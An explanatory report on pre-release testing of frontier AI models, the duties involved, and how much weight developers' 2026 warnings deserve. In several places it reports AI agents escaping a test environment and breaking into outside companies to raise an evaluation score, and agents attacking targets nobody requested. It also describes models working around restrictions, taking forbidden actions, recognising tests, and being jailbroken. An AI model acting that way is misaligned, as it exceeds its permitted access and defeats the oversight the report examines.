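# Who is responsible for testing powerful AI models before release, and how to respond when their developers raise the alarm

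## What pre-release testing is and which duties it involves

Pre-release testing examines an AI model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour before people outside the company that made it can use it. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and operate a computer, so nobody can list in advance everything its users will do with it. The developer (the company that trains the model) and any others involved in testing therefore try to find out what it can do before it is released.

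"Frontier" has no single definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of ability tests. Laws more often use proxies that are easier to measure, such as computing power, revenue or spending, and these can become outdated. Early rules used the computing power that went into a model's first phase of training, but the same paper points out that later training and extra computing at the time of use have since come to matter more. The US executive order of June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, with a classified threshold.

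### From training to release

Training has two phases. In the first, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In the second, the developer makes the model useful by repeatedly adjusting and testing it until the results meet the developer's specification. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and perhaps filters that block harmful requests. Testing therefore starts well before training ends, and testers often work on a snapshot, a saved intermediate version that may differ from what users get.

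The steps are easy to see with Claude Mythos Preview because its developer, Anthropic, handled the model in an unusual way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the dates. (A system card is a technical report on how a developer built, tested and deployed a system; Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares several.) Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very strong. Anthropic worried that a badly behaved model could damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on February 24, 2026. Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners that maintain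 important software, for defensive work.

"Release" can mean at least two things. Release to selected partners gives a few outsiders access under agreed terms, and general release gives everyone access. Internal use, in which a developer uses a model for its own work, comes before both. A rule that applied only to general release would not have covered Mythos Preview at any stage, including the six weeks when Anthropic's staff were already working with it.

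A developer can also release the same model to two audiences under different conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Because the two releases differ in who may use the model and which safeguards apply, testing the model without safeguards is not enough on its own to decide whether to release it.

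Problems discovered after release are harder to fix in open-weight models than in closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it. The developer of a closed model can still add a filter or withdraw access.

### The three kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. It published its first results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can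 autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. UK AISI soon tested a newer snapshot of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Other results of this kind come from comparing people. Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and had specialists judge whether the plans were feasible. Every plan had critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic took this as one sign that the model could not yet help as much as a world-leading specialist would. The company uses a version of the model without its usual safeguards for such tests, since a refusal would hide an ability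 that an attacker might later unlock.

In safeguard testing, testers leave a model's protections on and try to get it to do what those protections should prevent. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and usually report whether they found one and how many hours of expert work it took. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It also found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. Protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

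Those findings predate Fable 5, for which Anthropic reported better results. According to the company's statement in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, outsiders hunting for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and specialist firms failed too. This is good evidence that getting past the safeguards would take real effort, but it can't show that doing so is impossible. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks in such an exercise does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or time.

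An alignment evaluation measures whether a model behaves as its developer intends, even when it could gain by doing otherwise. For example, a tester might give a model a programming job that it cannot finish without a permission it lacks. A well-behaved model stops and reports the obstacle instead of working around the restriction and perhaps hiding that it did so.

Alignment test results read more like an overall judgement than a score. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet by essentially all available measures, but still judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be higher than for its earlier models (though "very low"). Both can be true because a more capable model can misbehave less often but do more damage when it does, and Anthropic had seen rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller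 model from June, similarly rates alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Outsiders also test alignment, and the AI Security Institute has published evaluations of three Claude models, one of them a pre-release snapshot. A particular problem for alignment tests is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is probably being tested and may behave differently as a result.

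### The parties

Six kinds of organisation recur in the arguments about who should do all this.

- Developers train the models and control access to them. Most leading ones have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.
- Independent evaluators stand outside both developers and government. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are examples, and they are small: Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff.
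- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- UK AISI is its British counterpart, with over 100 technical staff.
- The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the European rules for general-purpose models.
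- Legislatures can turn any of the arrangements in this field into a legal duty, or decline to.

Independent evaluators can do more than test a model. In an audit, they check whether a developer meets a stated standard or keeps its own commitments. In an embedded assessment, they get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents.

### History to 2024

The present arrangements began in 2023, when leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to test their systems internally and externally before release. The British government founded its institute the same year, around the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American institute followed from President Biden's 2023 executive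 order on AI and sat within NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency. Each was originally called an "AI Safety Institute". Their governments renamed them in 2025, and the American one became CAISI but kept much the same core work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

On August 29, 2024, the American institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after public release, and it planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, but Brundage and colleagues report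 that testing by the two institutes found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

### Five duties in one word

People who argue about who is responsible for testing are often talking about different duties. These include running the tests, paying for them, setting the standard a model must meet, deciding whether to release it, and answering for any harm it does despite the testing.

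One company can hold all of these duties, or five separate parties can divide them. In a hypothetical example, a developer called Larkfield has just finished training a model called Heron.

| Duty | Heron | Most frontier models today |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | An independent evaluator | The developer, plus outsiders it lets in |
| Setting the standard | A legislature, by statute | Mainly the developer, in its safety framework |
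| Deciding on release | A regulator | Usually the developer |
| Paying | Larkfield's insurer | Developers and philanthropies; taxpayers for government tests |
| Answering for harm | Larkfield | Unsettled |

Heron passes its tests and goes on sale. A month later, a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The evaluator ran every required test and the regulator applied the law as written, but the statute set limits on help with weapons and none on help with hacking. That leaves Larkfield to answer for a release that another party approved, under a standard Larkfield did not write. Larkfield will call this unfair, and the hospital will reply that Larkfield built Heron and profited from it. Returning the release decision to Larkfield would remove its excuse, but it would also remove the outside check.

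Real cases already show that applying a safety standard and deciding on release are separate duties. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that its safety framework did not require it to hold the model back from general release, but its management decided to hold it back anyway. That decision was discretionary and could go the other way next time. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. A licensing rule, under which no model may be released until a public authority approves it, would supply one by moving the decision to that authority. Pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast developers build frontier models, would act earlier, before there is a finished model to judge.

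Testers need access to a model, and whoever grants access can refuse it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI for pre-release testing while granting access to similar American organisations. UK AISI had no right to see the model, so its skill and budget made no difference.

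Private evaluators depend on philanthropy and on fees from the companies they assess, and an evaluator that needs another contract has a reason to be lenient. UK AISI, by contrast, has about £66 million a year of public funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator as other possible sources of money for evaluators, but don't yet recommend any of them because evidence is lacking.

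The duty to answer for harm is the least settled of the five. Courts and lawmakers have not decided what counts as reasonable care in deploying a frontier model, so a business that adopts one may learn only after an accident that a judge considers the business negligent. Brundage and colleagues think independent audits would help by giving careful companies evidence of their care before anything goes wrong. Some insurers have excluded AI-related harm from their policies.

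## Developers' warnings about their own models and how much weight they deserve

Much of the 2026 argument over these duties began with developers warning about models they had built. Some held a model back or stopped training one, while others only published an essay, and that difference matters when deciding how much to believe them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview meant to let its partners fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that less careful developers might soon have something similar. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations.

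Outsiders could check some of the evidence. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had already patched both. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes. These are short codes computed from a document that reveal nothing about its contents but let anyone confirm later that the document existed when the hash was published.

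Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The company also said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Claude Fable 5 followed two months later. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

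### How regulators first responded

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so officials had little reason to do the company a favour. Their alarm therefore deserves more weight.

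Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had given a different account, describing the decision as its own and mentioning only "ongoing discussions" with officials.

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10. On April 14, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said regulators must quickly understand Anthropic's Mythos model, which "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and public authorities. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos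 With Banks* (2026) listed the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre among the expected attendees. The group met on April 22 and declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

On May 15 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly told firms that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become "progressively more exposed". They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster and monitor their suppliers and open-source software. In a footnote, they said they did not intend any of this as a new expectation. The National Cyber Security Centre supplied practical guidance, including ten questions to ask when using AI to find flaws,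 which RegAlert lists with its copy of the statement.

Bailey also got Anthropic to agree to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). But *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that by the end of May the Bank and the FCA were saying they did not intend to regulate AI in the sector, partly because the technology was moving so fast.

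Financial supervisors have authority over banks but not over AI developers, so they focused on the banks that an attack might target. UK AISI tested the model itself.

### The calls to slow down, June to September

Anthropic published its next warning, *When AI builds itself*, on June 4. The paper reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic cautioned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the real gain. The company thought this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, and that people might then lose control.

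Anthropic asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, with a way for each developer to verify that the others had stopped. With such verification in place, it expected to stop if other developers at or near the frontier did. Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industrywide pause, which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote.

Four days later, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow them when needed. But in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) also listed an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They explained that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. That may be right, but it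 means OpenAI was asking for a way to slow AI development while planning to speed it up.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman paused training as a result, and that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies later petitioned Washington for a way to pace development. By September 9, OpenAI had issued a statement by its chief global affairs officer asking Congress for mandatory safety rules and shared standards on when to slow or stop (Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

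Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went furthest on September 12. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

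The essay proposes three steps:

1. Developers give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

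Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, backed the call the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already objected to confining superintelligence to a few institutions and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*.

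### From a warning to a reason to act

None of these statements shows by itself that a government should do anything. The argument from warning to action needs three premises:

1. The warning is informative, meaning that developers give it more often when the danger is real than when it isn't.
2. The recipient can do something that the developer cannot.
3. Acting costs less than the harm it averts.

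An example with invented numbers shows what "informative" means here. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are seriously dangerous, and that developers issue a warning that takes little effort, such as an essay, for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. There would then be 90 true alarms and 270 false ones, so a warning would raise the chance that a given model is dangerous from 10% to 25% (90 in 360).

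Suppose a warning requires a sacrifice from the developer, such as giving up sales. Developers then give it less often, for 60% of dangerous models and only 5% of safe ones. Among 100 dangerous models and 900 safe ones, that makes 60 true alarms and 45 false ones, so the chance that a model with a warning is dangerous rises to 60 in 105, or about 57%. The warning is more convincing because developers rarely make the sacrifice for a safe model. But they also don't make it for 40 of the 100 dangerous models, so a government that waits for it will often wait too long.

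The same warning from several companies is stronger evidence if they reached their conclusions separately. In the example, a warning that hurts the company giving it puts the chance at 57%. Adding a second warning that does its company little harm would raise the chance to 80% if it were independent, but would leave it at 57% if it only repeated the first. The September warnings were partly independent, since Amodei and Altman were both reacting to the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI had helped to word the employees' petition.

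The real warnings differ a good deal in what they cost.

| What the developer did | What it gave up | What limits the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview (April) | General sales, and up to $100 million in credits | Participants pay later, and a similar model went on sale in June |
| Anthropic asked for a verifiable pause (June) | Almost nothing | It would stop only if its rivals did |
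| OpenAI asked for an international body (June) | Almost nothing | Its own research plans stayed in place |
| OpenAI paused training (after the July break-in) | Time in a close race, including over two weeks on GPT-6 Astra | It had a security failure to repair anyway |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators (September) | Secrecy, and control over bad news | The promise costs little until the evaluators start work |

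### Marketing, self-interest and sincerity

Sceptics think developers' warnings help sell their models. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* rejects this argument, which is that customers want models powerful enough to threaten global security, so a dire warning is excellent advertising. The timing of the warnings adds to the suspicion. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public while calling for a possible slowdown.

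Newcomer replies that Anthropic grew out of worries about safety and has a long record of voicing them. It adds that this stance also helps the company recruit researchers, so being sincere is also good for business. But sincere people can be wrong. Newcomer recalls the self-driving car researchers who convinced themselves that their technology would soon be everywhere. Sincere pessimists also raise false alarms, and in the example above these make a warning weaker evidence, just as advertising does.

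David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, suspects a different motive. Developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, so slowing down is good business, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. This is a fair reason to doubt that developers are being altruistic, but it makes their warnings more believable, because fear of being sued gives a company a reason to hold back a dangerous model but not a safe one.

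Sacks also sees a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Complicated rules do tend to favour firms that can afford to comply. Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Lehane would apply frontier rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Such an exemption protects a small developer until it catches up with the leaders, when it would face the full burden. The suspicion of capture is therefore a good reason to read a company's draft law closely, but it is weak evidence about whether the company's model is dangerous.

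Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and the industry should not police itself.

### Checking the Mythos warning

Outside tests can help check a developer's warning without anyone having to guess its motives. UK AISI earns nothing from Claude subscriptions, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, in addition to the simulated network takeovers. In November 2025, the institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend,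 though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at attacking computer systems. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded targets, since the simulated network had no active defenders. They also do not test Anthropic's count of thousands of serious flaws.

Finding software flaws protects people only once the flaws are fixed. In June Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in Glasswing's first weeks, and that patching was now the bottleneck. Until a flaw is patched, an attacker with a similar model could find it too. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor guide to how much safer restricted access has made anyone.

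The warnings about self-improvement are harder to check, because most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Some of it depends on Claude's own judgement, because Anthropic used one copy of Claude to decide whether another had completed its task. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that campaigners asked for a pause in 2023 and humanity has survived without one. That survival is weak evidence about newer models with new abilities, and Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when there was little to learn from the models available.

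### What governments can add

Sacks answered Amodei's call with "go ahead". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, so they can slow it without any new law. This is right for a company's own models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI paused training, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, all without a law requiring it.

But a company cannot hold back anyone else's model. GPT-5.5 soon matched the first Mythos Preview result on UK AISI's simulated network, so Anthropic's restraint could only have gained a short delay. Anthropic had made the same point in June, saying that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little more. A government can bind companies that refuse to join a pause, negotiate with other governments, and warn the people who run vulnerable systems. Bessent and Powell, for example, could gather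 the heads of the big banks in a day.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much government help they need to coordinate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because a joint limit on AI progress might violate that law. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on September 13 that developers do not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation to start on shared standards.

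It is much less clear that governments could enforce a slowdown across borders. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that arms-control inspections took decades to build. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised the same problem with Altman's proposed international forum, since inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant but can see little of what happens in a data centre. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Treasury objected that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

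### What acting would cost

The more it costs to act on a warning, the more convincing the warning must be. To continue the invented example, suppose that delaying a dangerous model would avert $1 billion of damage and delaying a safe one would avert none. A $200 million delay is worth it if the chance of danger exceeds 20%, so the cheap warning is enough. A $400 million delay is worth it only if the chance exceeds 40%, which takes the costly warning. A $10 million precaution is worth it once the chance exceeds 1%, so it is justified here even without a warning.

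The regulators' response to Mythos is easy to defend because meeting with bank chiefs takes very little effort, and faster patching is useful whether or not Anthropic exaggerated.

The most drastic response is to slow all frontier AI development. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much value a slowdown would destroy. Delay also harms people who are waiting for cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also forecasts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a botnet, and nobody outside his company can yet verify that forecast.

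Testing a model before release is much less disruptive than slowing all frontier AI development, since it delays only one product at a time. A warning too weak to justify a general slowdown can therefore still justify testing, and the results give governments better evidence than the developer's word.

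## Calls to action from employees, professionals, campaigners and lawmakers

In 2026, AI developers' employees, conservative activists, state legislators and the head of the UN published calls for action, adding to the pressure from developers' own warnings. Most of these calls resemble *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

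No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. The White House commitments and the Bletchley summit came within eight months, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity might have led to both even without the letter. In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates.

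Most of the 2026 calls were milder. The best known, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from the developers' own staff.

| Call | Who made it | Addressed to | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First letter, May 18 | More than 60 allies of President Trump | Trump | Mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models | A voluntary testing order on June 2 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28 | 1,134 employees at first | US government | Support for international tools to pace automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
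| Cyber-defence letter, August 27 | OpenAI and more than 100 others | Developers and governments | The best models for hospitals and other defenders, plus public money | Nothing clearly traceable to it |
| State lawmakers' statement, September 3 | Five legislators from three states | Developers | A Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that outsiders can verify | A voluntary accord with Trump, mainly on other measures |
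| Letter to the Senate, September 16 | Civil-society groups | US Senate | Binding standards and mandatory independent audits | Competing bills |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | Themselves | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts | No deadlines or common risk limits |
| UN call, November 23 | Secretary-General António Guterres | All governments | A global framework within a year | The year runs to November 2027 |
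| Irreplaceable campaign, early December | An advocacy group | Congress | A halt to all frontier development | Too recent to judge |

### What the employees signed

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

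The list grew to 1,324 names by early August, according to Willison. akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first day's list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the people on that first list, 267, signed anonymously, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed by name.

The signatories were a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough, and employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. Support was much stronger near the top of the companies, which matters more for what they do next.

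The 1,134 signatories also disagreed with one another, and not all of them support a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

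The cautious wording attracted people like Sawyer but annoyed those who wanted more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is small or very large. He argued that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that the engineers would look bad if they merely announced that better commutes were "not guaranteed". Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the letter but rejects its aim, arguing that people should abandon the project of replacing human workers.

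The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects different objections from opponents of a slowdown. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait, but the employees had asked for an international effort because of this concern. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories that "they could just stop". This is a fair reply to Dario Amodei, who could stop Anthropic's training, but much less fair to an engineer there, who could only quit.

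### Calls for tests, pacts and money

In the Humans First letter, a conservative group made a more specific request, that the government test and approve the most powerful models before deployment, with the seriousness it applies to aviation and nuclear systems, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, signed the letter. By then, officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea of government approval. In October the group published a wider platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026).

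The September letter to the Senate instead called for Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, with mandatory audits by independent bodies, and to leave states free to go further. The signatories wanted models examined before internal as well as external deployment, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They included Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

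There are fewer separate movements behind these letters than there are letters. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists people from the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute among the Humans First signatories, and both organisations signed the letter to the Senate. Encode AI, which had helped organise the employees' statement, signed the Senate letter too. The left and right do agree, but some of the same people may be behind all three letters.

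Unlike most others calling for action, the state lawmakers have already passed AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 and Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, both in 2025. Daniel Didech wrote the 2026 Illinois law that was the first to require outside safety auditors, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Yet they and two colleagues asked developers to agree on a pace among themselves immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) explained that government would probably be too slow, though they did not want the pact to replace legislation. They left open what the pact would limit and what would happen to a company that broke it.

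The cyber-defence letter had the most powerful signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard. According to The Irish Times, they wanted developers to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, and they wanted governments to help coordinate and fund the defence. Several signatories sell the models or security services that this funding would buy. The advice may still be good, because hospitals benefit from fixing their software regardless of who profits.

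The Paris Call and the UN call brought in governments, but both are weak so far. The Next Web reported in November that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had joined the Paris Call, while the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The Paris Call also promises outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each signatory decide when that is. Guterres wants independent oversight as part of his framework, according to Al Jazeera, but he can't impose it on any country.

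Some critics have gone to court instead. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* on a suit against federal agencies that have disclosed little about how they test frontier models. Even a modest win could help, because nobody can judge a government's tests without knowing what they are.

### Leaving, staying, reporting and refusing

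Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September. In a newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. On October 8, Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

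Other employees share the fear but have stayed at their companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

Suppose Mara tests models at Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section. She finds that Heron sometimes copies passwords it comes across during a task. Her manager wants to release Heron in nine days without more tests.

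**Leaving.** If Mara thinks Larkfield is dangerous, she can resign so that her skill no longer helps it. Giving up a good salary also makes her warning more credible. The objection is that Larkfield will replace her with somebody less worried and release Heron on schedule. This objection is strongest for testers, because their leaving may only make the testing worse, while an engineer who makes models more capable slows the company at least slightly by leaving.

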